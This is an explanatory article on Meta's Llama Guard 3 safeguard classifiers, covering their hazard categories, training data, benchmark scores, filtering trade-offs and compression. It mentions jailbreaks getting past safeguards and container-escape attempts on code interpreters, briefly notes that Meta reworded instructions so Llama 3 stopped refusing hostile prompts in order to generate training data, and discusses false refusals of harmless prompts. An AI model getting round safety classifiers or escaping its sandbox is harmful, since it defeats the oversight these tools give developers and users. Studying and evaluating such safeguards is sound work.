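# Llama Guard 3: Meta's 8B, 1B and 11B Vision safeguard models

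## What Llama Guard 3 is and how it reaches a verdict

Llama Guard 3 is a family of safeguard models that Meta released in 2024. A safeguard model is a classifier, separate from the chatbot, that labels the messages going into or coming out of the chatbot as safe or unsafe so that the application can block the unsafe ones. The three models are 8B, 1B and 11B Vision, where B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Only the Vision model accepts images. Meta published the weights of all three, so developers can run them on their own machines and train them further.

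### Why add a safeguard to a model that already refuses

Chat models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 are trained to refuse harmful requests, but users find phrasings, usually called jailbreaks, that draw a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level defences, which change the chatbot itself, from system-level ones, which sit around it. Adding a safeguard means an attacker has to get past it as well as the model's own training.

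How much this helps depends on whether the two defences fail on the same messages. Llama Guard 3 starts from the same Llama base models as the chatbots Meta designed it to protect, so they likely share some blind spots. Meta warns in *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the 8B version, that the limits of the pretraining data may also limit the classifier, and that crafted text may bypass it.

A separate model also lets the developer control the rules. A homework helper for children and a writing tool for crime novelists need different limits, and retraining a chatbot for each is expensive. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) found earlier content filters a poor fit for chatbots. Tools such as the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service did not distinguish a user's question from an AI's answer. Each enforced one fixed policy, and developers couldn't train the tools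 further because they could only access them through an online service.

The price is that a safeguard blocks some harmless messages as well, and every check takes computing time.

### From Llama Guard to the three sizes of Llama Guard 3

Meta announced Purple Llama, a project for open safety tools, on December 7, 2023, and released the first Llama Guard as part of it that month. Llama Guard 2 followed with Llama 3 on April 18, 2024 (Meta, 2024). Meta released the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 in July and described it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical paper dated July 23. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announced the 1B and 11B Vision versions on September 25. Llama Guard 4 followed in 2025.

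| Model | Released | Base model | Input | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Text | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Text | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Text in eight languages; tool calls | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | Text in eight languages | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B-INT4 | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B, pruned and quantized | Text in eight languages | 13 |
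| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | English text with one image | 13 |

The eight languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A tool call is a request from a chatbot to another program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter that runs code the chatbot writes.

The two 1B models are easy to confuse. The plain 1B model is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which means Meta trained that general-purpose model further on labelled conversations. To make the 1B-INT4 version fit on a phone, Meta also removed parts of the network that contribute little (pruning) and stored the remaining numbers with 4 bits each (quantization). In its September announcement, Meta called the compressed model "Llama Guard 3 1B" and said its size had dropped from 2,858 MB to 438 MB. But in the model card, Meta lists two versions, with separate test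 results for each.

### One classification, step by step

To classify a message, the developer's software first fills in a text template. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has the full wording. The template opens with an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of one role, either "User" or "Agent" (the AI model). It then lists the hazard categories, each with a code from S1 upward, followed by the conversation. It ends with instructions to assess only the last message of the chosen role and to give the answer in a fixed format.

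The role determines whether the model classifies a prompt or a response. In prompt classification, it judges the user's message, and the software must leave the AI's reply out of the conversation. In response classification, it judges the AI's reply, with the user's message included as context. An application can use prompt classification to stop a message before the chatbot answers (input filtering), response classification to stop a reply before the user sees it (output filtering), or both.

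Inan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Because the question is safe and only the answer is unsafe, a filter that checked just the user's message would let this exchange through. The reverse happens when a chatbot responds safely to an unsafe prompt, for example by refusing a request for bomb-making instructions.

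Llama Guard 3 then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as any language model does. If it finds no violation, the answer is "safe". Otherwise the first line is "unsafe" and the second lists the codes of the violated categories, for example "S1,S2".

There is more information in the first token than the word itself. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of "unsafe" in first position serves as a score:

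*score = P(first token is "unsafe", given the filled-in template)*

The software flags the message if this score is at or above a threshold. Meta used a threshold of 0.5 in its tests of Llama Guard 2, according to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*. Developers can choose another value, unless their software reads only the generated word. A lower threshold catches more unsafe messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

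### Dropping and rewriting categories

Since the category list is ordinary text inside the template, a developer can change it without retraining the model. A medical service might remove S6 (Specialized Advice) because that category covers much of what the service does. Developers can also rewrite a description, add a category, or include a few labelled examples for each category.

Deleting a category from the prompt would have little effect if the model had memorized the full list, so Inan and colleagues varied the list when they trained the first Llama Guard. In some examples, they removed random categories that the message did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering so that the model had to rely on the descriptions rather than learn that a given code always meant violence.

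This flexibility has limits. In the discussion thread *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the developer celmore25 described a rule against discussing competitors of the bank JP Morgan. Llama Guard 2 kept answering "safe" for a test conversation in which the user asked about opening a savings account with Goldman Sachs. A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the original wording scored 0.020. A longer description that named Goldman Sachs and other rivals raised the score to 0.148, and an added note stating that the conversation broke the rule raised it to 0.202.

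All three scores are well below 0.5. The Meta employee advised writing fuller descriptions, picking a different threshold or training the model further on the new rule. One score covers the whole list, so a threshold low enough for the banking rule would also flag more harmless messages under every other category. One way to avoid this is to run the model a second time with only the unusual category in the template. Inan and colleagues used the same one-category method to measure performance for each category.

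### The fourteen hazard categories

Thirteen of the categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that drew up a shared list of hazards for testing AI systems. Meta added the fourteenth for the 8B model, to cover chatbots that can run code.

| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | Enabling or endorsing violence against people or animals, such as terrorism, murder or kidnapping |
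| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | Enabling or endorsing fraud, theft, drug and weapons offences, labour trafficking or hacking |
| S3 | Sex-Related Crimes | Enabling or endorsing sex trafficking, sexual assault, sexual harassment or prostitution |
| S4 | Child Sexual Exploitation | Describing, enabling or endorsing the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | Verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation |
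| S6 | Specialized Advice | Financial, medical or legal advice, or assurances that something dangerous is safe |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive, nonpublic personal details that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security |
| S8 | Intellectual Property | Content that may violate someone else's intellectual property rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or high-yield explosives |
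| S10 | Hate | Demeaning or dehumanizing people over traits such as race, religion or disability |
| S11 | Suicide & Self-Harm | Enabling or encouraging suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual Content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | Factually incorrect information about how, when or where to vote |
| S14 | Code Interpreter Abuse | Attempts to misuse a code interpreter, for example to overload a system or break out of the container that isolates it |

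The verdict does not indicate severity. A reply with investment tips and a reply with a recipe for nerve gas both get the verdict "unsafe", and only the category code differs. The wording of the categories varies slightly between Meta's documents. The table follows the model card, where S12 covers only erotica. In the longer descriptions that Meta offers for pasting into the template, S12 also covers depictions of nude adults, and S6 lacks the clause about dangerous things.

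Defamation, Intellectual Property and Elections are particularly difficult to judge because the text alone often does not contain enough information. A claim that a mayor took bribes is defamatory only if it is false, which the wording does not show. A voting deadline that was correct when Meta collected its training data may be wrong a year later. Whether a passage infringes copyright can depend on who owns it and whether the user has a licence. Llama Guard 3 does not look anything up, so it can rely only on the conversation and the facts it learned in training.

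Meta left Defamation and Elections out of Llama Guard 2 for this reason and recommended pairing the model with a system that retrieves current information. Llama Guard 3 includes both categories, though it has no better access to facts. Meta calls Llama Guard 3 a good baseline for generic uses and advises "more complex systems" for uses where these three hazards matter most.

### How to read the scores

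Four measures describe how well a classifier's labels match the correct ones. Suppose a test set holds 100 unsafe and 100 safe messages, and the classifier flags 80 of the unsafe ones and 5 of the safe ones.

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe: 80/85 = 0.94.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: 5/100 = 0.05.
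- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.86 here. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both parts are high.

If the developer lowers the threshold and the classifier now flags 90 unsafe and 15 safe messages, F1 rises slightly to 0.88, but the FPR triples to 0.15. A filter with a better F1 can therefore annoy far more users. Meta also reports AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds.

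Precision and F1 depend on the share of messages that are unsafe, too. In most applications unsafe messages are rare. With 100 unsafe messages among 10,000, the original classifier would still flag 80 of the unsafe ones, but also 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Recall and FPR stay the same, while precision drops from 0.94 to 0.14, so about six out of seven flagged messages would be harmless.

The remaining two measures apply to the whole system, chatbot and safeguard together. The violation rate (VR) is the share of test prompts to which the system gives an unsafe answer, and the false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless test prompts that it refuses. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta measured VR on prompts written to provoke harmful answers and FRR on borderline prompts, which sound risky but have a safe answer, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.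 Because the prompts were chosen this way, neither rate is an estimate for everyday traffic.

These rates depend on the chatbot's own behavior as well as the classifier's scores. For example, a chatbot might answer 10% of the hostile prompts unsafely and refuse 5% of the borderline ones. If the recall of 0.80 and FPR of 0.05 from the first example hold for the chatbot's replies, output filtering would block four fifths of the unsafe answers, reducing VR from 10% to 2%. It would also block 5% of the good answers to borderline prompts, raising FRR from 5% to 9.75%.

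Assuming that the figures hold is optimistic. The unsafe replies that reach the filter are the ones the chatbot's own training failed to prevent, and they may be harder to recognize than the average unsafe reply in a test set. Borderline prompts are designed to resemble unsafe ones, which tends to increase false positives.

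## The 8B model of July 2024 and its tests alongside Llama 3

Meta tested the 8B model on its own by having it classify messages that already had correct labels. Meta also placed it around Llama 3.1 405B, its largest chatbot at the time, and measured how many unsafe answers still got through. The classifier did considerably better on the labelled messages.

### Where the training data came from

The starting point was the English data from the first Llama Guard. Meta made it by having Llama 2 and Llama 3 answer prompts from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For Llama Guard 3, Meta added four kinds of examples:

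- **Conversations in other languages.** Some have a single exchange and others several. Meta had found while training Llama 3 itself that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages.
- **Harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.** These come in several languages, and their purpose is to lower the false positive rate.
- **Search-tool replies.** Llama 3 wrote answers based on results from the Brave Search engine.
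- **Code-interpreter requests.** One language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another model without safety training wrote code that carried them out. Meta concentrated on safe examples that were close to being unsafe.

Training a classifier requires many unsafe replies, but chatbots with safety training produce few. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta got more by wording its instructions so that the model would stop refusing hostile prompts.

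Llama 3 then labelled the generated replies, and both human annotators and Llama 3 helped clean the data. User prompts were much harder to label than replies, for both people and Llama 3. The human labels were slightly better, especially on borderline prompts.

Using Llama 3 as a labeller can pass its errors on to the classifier. If Llama 3 fails to recognise some kind of reply as harmful, it may both give that reply as a chatbot and label it "safe" in the training data, so the classifier learns to let it through. Human review reduces this problem, but only for errors that the reviewers notice.

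### How the classifier did on its own

On Meta's English test set for response classification, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 0.040. The figures for Llama Guard 2 were 0.877 and 0.081, so the new version wrongly flagged about half as many safe replies. OpenAI's GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.805 and a false positive rate of 0.152, but it was at a disadvantage because it had only a description of the categories in its prompt, while Llama Guard 3 had been trained on examples labelled with them.

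The gains in the other seven languages were uneven. These scores combine prompts and responses:

| Language | F1, Llama Guard 2 | F1, Llama Guard 3 | FPR, Llama Guard 2 | FPR, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| German | 0.795 | 0.877 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| Hindi | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| Italian | 0.681 | 0.873 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Portuguese | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
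| Spanish | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| Thai | 0.822 | 0.834 | 0.078 | 0.030 |

Italian improved most. In Spanish, F1 did not improve and the FPR rose from 0.001 to 0.023. The FPR also rose in French and Portuguese, although F1 rose too. F1 can hold steady or rise despite more false positives only if recall rises, so in these three languages the new model catches more unsafe messages but also blocks more safe ones. In Spanish, this looks more like the effect of a lower threshold than of a better classifier.

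Llama Guard 2 did well for a model built on Llama 3 8B, which Meta had intended only for English. The base model's pretraining text included other languages, which probably helped. GPT-4 scored below Llama Guard 3 in all seven languages, and its false positive rates were between 0.123 and 0.207.

Meta also published separate scores for prompts and responses, along with scores for a quantized version of the model:

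| Test set | Precision | Recall | FPR | Recall, INT8 | FPR, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.045 |
| English responses | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.040 | 0.925 | 0.040 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.054 | 0.892 | 0.051 |
| Multilingual responses | 0.929 | 0.805 | 0.033 | 0.785 | 0.031 |
| Tool-use prompts | 0.884 | 0.958 | 0.126 | 0.946 | 0.134 |
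| Tool-use responses | 0.774 | 0.884 | 0.176 | 0.865 | 0.155 |

The classifier's main weakness is multilingual responses, where it misses about one in five unsafe replies, compared with one in fourteen in English. Applications that rely on output filtering therefore give users of other languages less protection.

The INT8 version uses 8 bits per number instead of 16, which makes the file about 40% smaller and the model cheaper to run. Most scores barely change. The largest drop in recall is 0.020, on multilingual responses, where recall was already lowest.

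For tool calls, Meta also compared the models on search and code interpreters separately:

| Model | F1, search | FPR, search | F1, code interpreter | FPR, code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.683 | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.856 | 0.174 | 0.885 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.636 | 0.90 |

On code interpreter abuse, GPT-4 flagged nine out of ten safe items. Its F1 score was 0.636, the same as a program that flagged everything would get on a test set with 47% unsafe items. Llama Guard 2 had no category for this kind of abuse, so the comparison with it mainly confirms that the new training data worked. Llama Guard 3's false positive rates on tools are still three to four times its rate on English responses, possibly because the safe test items, like the safe training examples, were close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

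### What 4% false positives means in ordinary traffic

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies in English, 100 of them (1%) unsafe. With a recall of 0.931 and a false positive rate of 0.040, Llama Guard 3 flags 93 of the unsafe replies and 396 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 93 of the 489 flags, about 19%, are correct. If a company suspended an account after a single flag, about four in five suspensions would follow a harmless reply.

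Meta's reported precision is 0.947 because unsafe replies are far more common in its test set. If *p* is the share of unsafe replies, then

*precision = 0.931p / (0.931p + 0.040(1 − p))*

Setting this to 0.947 and solving gives a *p* of about 0.43, so roughly 43% of Meta's test set is unsafe. If 10% were unsafe, precision would be about 0.72.

### Whose definition of "unsafe" the test follows

Meta cautions that comparing safeguard models is not straightforward. Each model follows its own policy on what counts as unsafe and should do better on a test set whose labels follow that policy. The labels in Meta's comparisons follow the MLCommons categories, on which Meta trained Llama Guard 3.

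Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.945 for the first Llama Guard on prompts from their own test set, but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public collection of real user prompts labeled under a different policy. It still beat the other tools they tried on ToxicChat.

Meta's model card mentions only one public test set, XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama Guard 3 matched Llama Guard 2's F1 score on XSTest and had a lower false positive rate. Its results on other public sets were weaker. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that it missed up to 46% of unsafe replies.

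### How much the filters helped Llama 3.1 405B

For the system tests, Meta collected more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. The hostile prompts range from direct requests to elaborate jailbreaks, and some span several messages. Native speakers wrote prompts in the other languages, and Meta sometimes added translations from English. Meta acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the results because the prompts are internal.

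The table shows how VR and FRR changed relative to the 405B model without a safeguard. The last row is the plain average of the eight languages.

| Language | VR, input filter | VR, output filter | VR, both | FRR, input filter | FRR, output filter | FRR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
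| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +27% | +5% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +35% | +13% | +39% |
| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +26% | +10% | +27% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |
| Average | −49% | −52% | −65% | +42% | +12% | +46% |

Meta's headline figure, an average 65% cut in violations, matches the result for both filters together. Output filtering alone achieves most of that cut and increases refusals about a quarter as much.

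Input filtering has a bigger downside than output filtering because it gives the chatbot no chance to answer a risky prompt safely, according to the Llama Guard 4 model card on NVIDIA's website. The card also says that input filtering reduced violations more in some internal tests. With Llama Guard 3, it did so only in English and Thai, and by small margins.

These percentages are relative changes, so their practical effect depends on the starting rates. If the unfiltered model answered 10% of hostile English prompts unsafely and refused 10% of borderline ones, output filtering would lower VR to 2.5% and raise FRR to 12.5%. Using both filters would bring VR to 1.4% and FRR to 20.2%. Adding the input filter would therefore prevent 11 more unsafe answers per 1,000 hostile prompts but cause 77 more refusals per 1,000 borderline ones. If FRR started at 2% instead, it would cause only about 15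 more refusals per 1,000.

For the same reason, the smaller FRR increases outside English do not prove that the filter makes fewer mistakes there. A 29% increase from a high starting rate can add more refusals than a doubling from a low one.

The output filter also removed fewer unsafe answers than the classifier's recall would suggest. In English, recall on labelled responses was 0.931, but output filtering cut violations by only 75%. In the other seven languages, recall was 0.805 and the average cut was 48%. The gap is probably due partly to harder cases and to harms that both the chat model and the classifier miss, though the two tests also use different prompts.

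The two filters also miss some of the same violations. If their errors were independent, using both in English would leave 6% of the original violations (0.24 × 0.25), but 14% remained. Some overlap is expected, since the same model does both jobs.

Meta also compared the 405B model with three unnamed competitors. With Llama Guard, the model was at least as safe in every supported language as the two competitors Meta accessed online, and Meta describes its false refusal rates as competitive.

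### Results by hazard category

Because developers can switch categories on and off, Meta broke down the English violations by category. The rows run from the largest cut with the output filter to the smallest:

| Category | Input filter | Output filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Sexual Content | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% |
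| Intellectual Property | −88% | −100% | −100% |
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% |
| Non-Violent Crimes | −80% | −80% | −100% |
| Sex-Related Crimes | −75% | −75% | −88% |
| Specialized Advice | −70% | −70% | −70% |
| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% |
| Violent Crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | −53% | −47% | −59% |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | −62% | −31% | −62% |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% |

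A footnote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the zeros for Indiscriminate Weapons to rates too low for the test to measure. The 405B model gave too few unsafe answers about such weapons for a filter to show any effect, so the zeros are not evidence that the safeguard failed. Meta adds that they do not mean the true rates are zero.

The other percentages suggest that each row is based on very few violations. The Hate figures match 4, 9 and 10 violations removed out of 11, and the Suicide & Self-Harm figures match 8, 4 and 8 out of 13. Each of the ten rows with figures other than 0% and 100% fits a total of 17 violations or fewer. Larger totals could produce the same percentages, but are unlikely to do so in every row. With 11 violations, a single answer shifts the result by nine percentage points, so small differences between categories mean little.

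That also means the perfect scores for Defamation and Elections may overstate the model's ability. Meta warns that the model may lack the facts to judge these categories. A prompt written to provoke a smear or a voting hoax often makes its purpose obvious, so the resulting answer is easier to catch than a plausible falsehood in an ordinary conversation.

The table shows the benefit of each category, but Meta reports the increase in false refusals only for all categories together. A developer deciding which categories to keep therefore can't tell which ones cause the most false refusals.

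### Code interpreters and cyberattacks

The category table omits Code Interpreter Abuse, and the Llama 3 paper's safety test for tool use covers only search. In a separate cybersecurity test, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious code-interpreter prompts and the 70B model with 3.8%. The paper does not report how much Llama Guard 3 would reduce these rates.

Meta published such a test the same day in a companion paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The test used prompts that ask a model to attack the system running its code, for instance by breaking out of its container. With Llama Guard 3 in place, the compliance rate fell to 0.

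The size of this improvement is unclear. Wan and colleagues report a rate of 1% for the unguarded 405B model, about a tenth of the rate in the Llama 3 paper, although both papers refer to CyberSecEval's prompts for code interpreter abuse. If 1% is right, the safeguard had little room to lower the rate. The test also used single prompts without jailbreaks. Wan and colleagues expect real attackers to find ways around both the safeguard and the model's own training, and consider monitoring and a secure sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) essential.

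Meta also tested requests for help with cyberattacks, which Llama Guard 3 classifies under Non-Violent Crimes. Using both filters cut violations by 50.4% for the 405B model and 53.9% for the 70B model. In the Llama 3 paper's category table, the same set-up removed all violations under Non-Violent Crimes, so the result depends heavily on the prompts Meta used.

False refusals followed the same pattern as in the language tests. On borderline cybersecurity prompts, the false refusal rate was 2% with output filtering alone and 10% with both filters.

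## The 1B models for phones and the 11B model for images

The 8B model takes up 14.9 GB at 16 bits per weight, more memory than most phones have. An app that runs its chatbot on the phone would have to send every message to a server for checking, which would lose the privacy of running locally. In September 2024 Meta released two smaller text classifiers, 1B and 1B-INT4, along with an 11B Vision model for conversations that include a picture.

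### How Meta shrank the 1B model

Llama 3.2 1B, the base of both 1B models, was already a product of compression. Meta made it by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training the smaller network to reproduce the output probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. For 1B-INT4, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4*, describe a second round of compression:

| Step | Change | Size afterwards |
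|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 billion numbers at 16 bits each | 2.8 GB |
| Prune the network | 16 blocks to 12, MLP width 8,192 to 6,400 | 2.1 GB |
| Quantize the linear layers | 16 bits to 4 | 0.9 GB |
| Quantize the embedding table | 16 bits to 4 | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output layer | 128,000 tokens to 20 | 0.4 GB |

The starting size counts one large table twice. A Llama model has an embedding table, which turns each of its roughly 128,000 tokens into a list of 2,048 numbers, and an output layer, which turns such a list back into a score for every token. Llama 3.2 1B uses the same numbers for both, so it has only about 1.2 billion parameters. The phone software Meta chose cannot share them, so it needs a second copy. Meta describes the reduction as sevenfold, but the megabyte figures in its announcement give 6.5. Counting the table once would make the starting size about 2.3 GB and the reduction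 a little over fivefold.

### Choosing what to remove

The network between the embedding table and the output layer is a stack of blocks. Each block takes in a token's list of numbers (a vector), adds something to it and passes it on. A block that adds very little is a candidate for removal. Fedorov and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between the vector that enters a block and the one that leaves it:

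*similarity = average of (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ × ‖x_out‖)*

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the block leaves the vector's direction unchanged and drops as the direction changes more. Fedorov and colleagues estimated the average over a few thousand batches of 256 training examples.

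The metric comes from *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which defines a block's influence as 1 minus the similarity and removes the blocks with the lowest influence, meaning those with the highest similarity. Fedorov and colleagues write the reverse, that blocks with low similarity make a small update and can be removed. This is almost certainly an error in the text and not in the pruning itself, because blocks that make a small update have high similarity. Anyone reimplementing the method from that sentence would remove the blocks that change the vector most.

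Removing about a quarter of a model's layers can hurt some tasks much more than others. When Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 55.0 to 52.2. Llama 2 7B also kept most of its MMLU score after losing 27% of its parameters, but its score for summarizing articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. A safeguard model only has to give a short verdict, so this kind of pruning may harm it less than it would a chatbot.

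Later work casts doubt on cosine similarity as a measure of a layer's importance. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed single layers from three models and measured the loss of accuracy. One layer of OLMo looked unimportant by cosine similarity, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Later layers can amplify a small change made early in the stack. Across all three models, the metric ranked layers substantially wrong in 53.6% of cases.

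The finding does not show that Meta removed the wrong blocks, because Meta trained the model further after pruning, which can repair some of the damage. But the model had only 16 blocks, so testing the removal of each one would have taken 16 extra evaluations. Fedorov and colleagues do not report doing this.

Meta also narrowed the blocks that remained. Each contains a sub-network called an MLP, which expands the vector to 8,192 values, called neurons, before shrinking it again. Fedorov and colleagues estimated the average square of each neuron's value. Neurons that are nearly always close to zero have little effect on the result, so Meta could remove them and reduce the width to 6,400. Together the two cuts removed about 375 million parameters, nearly 40% of those in the blocks.

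### Four bits per weight

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, here the integers from −8 to 7. To store a weight θ this way, the software divides it by a scale *s*, rounds it and keeps the integer. Multiplying by *s* recovers an approximate weight:

*s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 7.5*

*stored integer = round(θ / s), limited to the range −8 to 7*

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.15, so *s* is 0.02. A weight of 0.033 becomes 1.65, which rounds to 2, and the recovered weight is 0.04. One unusually large weight makes *s* larger and the rounding coarser for the whole group. The linear layers (the large grids of weights that perform most of the network's computation) therefore use groups of only 256 weights, each with its own scale.

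Rounding a finished model in this way can hurt its accuracy. Meta instead used quantization-aware training, in which the network computes with rounded weights while it learns, so training can compensate for the rounding errors. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change to it would affect the model's error, but a tiny change usually leaves the rounded weight the same. Meta used the standard workaround, which is to round the weights when computing the model's output but ignore the rounding when computing the corrections to the weights.

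The embedding table needed no such training. It held 23% of the pruned model's parameters, and Fedorov and colleagues found that simply rounding its values barely affected accuracy. They also reduced the inputs to each linear layer to 8 bits while the model runs, which lets the phone's processor do faster arithmetic but doesn't make the file smaller.

### An output layer for 20 tokens

A chatbot may need any token in its vocabulary, but Llama Guard 3 only ever writes verdicts. Its answers use 20 tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, the letter S, a comma, a line break and an end marker. The full output layer has one column of 2,048 weights for each of about 128,000 tokens, or 262.6 million weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

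*262.6 million × 0.5 bytes = 131.3 MB*

Keeping only the 20 columns leaves 40,960 weights, about 20 kilobytes. This is the only compression step specific to a classifier, and it barely reduces accuracy because the discarded columns scored words that are never needed in the model's output. The software expands the 20 scores back to the original format, so developers can use the model as before. Custom categories, however, can only use the numbers 1 to 14.

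The list includes the number 14, even though Meta did not optimize the 1B model for S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse) and directs developers to the 8B model for that category.

### Learning from the 8B model

In ordinary fine-tuning, the correct answer for a borderline message is simply "unsafe". Distillation replaces that label with a larger model's probabilities, for example 70% "unsafe" and 30% "safe", which also tell the small model how close the case was. The training error is the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions:

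*error = −Σ P_teacher(token) × log P_student(token)*

The sum runs over the possible tokens, and the error is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Fedorov and colleagues report that distillation raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over standard fine-tuning on Meta's internal test data.

"Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4: Compact and Efficient Safeguard for Human-AI Conversations" names Llama Guard 2 8B as the small model's teacher in its introduction, but Llama Guard 3 8B in its section on distillation. The second is much more likely. Meta's model card also names Llama Guard 3 8B, and Llama Guard 2 had no category for Defamation or Elections, so it could not have taught the small model to recognize them.

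### What the compression cost

The scores below come from Meta's internal test set, with F1 first and the false positive rate second:

| Language | 8B | 1B | 1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.904 / 0.084 |
| French | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.873 / 0.072 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.851 / 0.060 | 0.847 / 0.135 |
| Italian | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 |
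| Spanish | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.840 / 0.084 | 0.855 / 0.084 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.798 / 0.108 | 0.844 / 0.112 |
| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.815 / 0.088 | 0.782 / 0.104 |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 / 0.034 | 0.819 / 0.099 | 0.825 / 0.130 |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 0.048 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.833 / 0.121 |

In English, the compressed model scores slightly better than the plain 1B model, even though its file is about a seventh of the size. Distillation probably explains this. Meta describes using a teacher only for the compressed model, and the English gain of 0.005 is smaller than the 0.013 that Fedorov and colleagues attribute to distillation. A plain 1B model trained with the same teacher might well have scored higher than the compressed one.

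The smaller models' drop in performance is easier to see outside English, mainly in false positives. Averaged over the eight other languages, the 8B model wrongly flags 4% of safe messages, the plain 1B model 8% and 1B-INT4 11%. Average F1 changes much less, falling from 0.888 for the 8B model to 0.854 for the plain 1B model and 0.845 for 1B-INT4.

In Fedorov and colleagues' table, the compressed model's F1 is equal to or better than the plain 1B's in four of the eight non-English languages (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese), and its false positive rate is not lower in any. Yet they claim in their introduction that both measures are better in five. The "five" may be left over from the September model card, which also has scores for Thai. With Thai included, F1 is equal or better in five languages out of nine.

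Several scores changed between the model card and the November paper. Hindi F1 rose from 0.564 to 0.782 for 1B-INT4 and from 0.680 to 0.815 for the plain 1B. The figures for the 8B model and GPT-4 stayed the same, which suggests Meta retested or changed the small models and kept the test set. Fedorov and colleagues do not explain the difference, so a developer who needs Hindi has good reason to test the downloaded model first.

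Some of the test sets may also be small. The French false positive rates in the table, together with GPT-4's 0.157, exactly match 3, 1, 6 and 13 errors on 83 safe messages. Larger sets could produce the same rates, but if the French set has 83 safe messages, the plain and compressed models differ by five errors.

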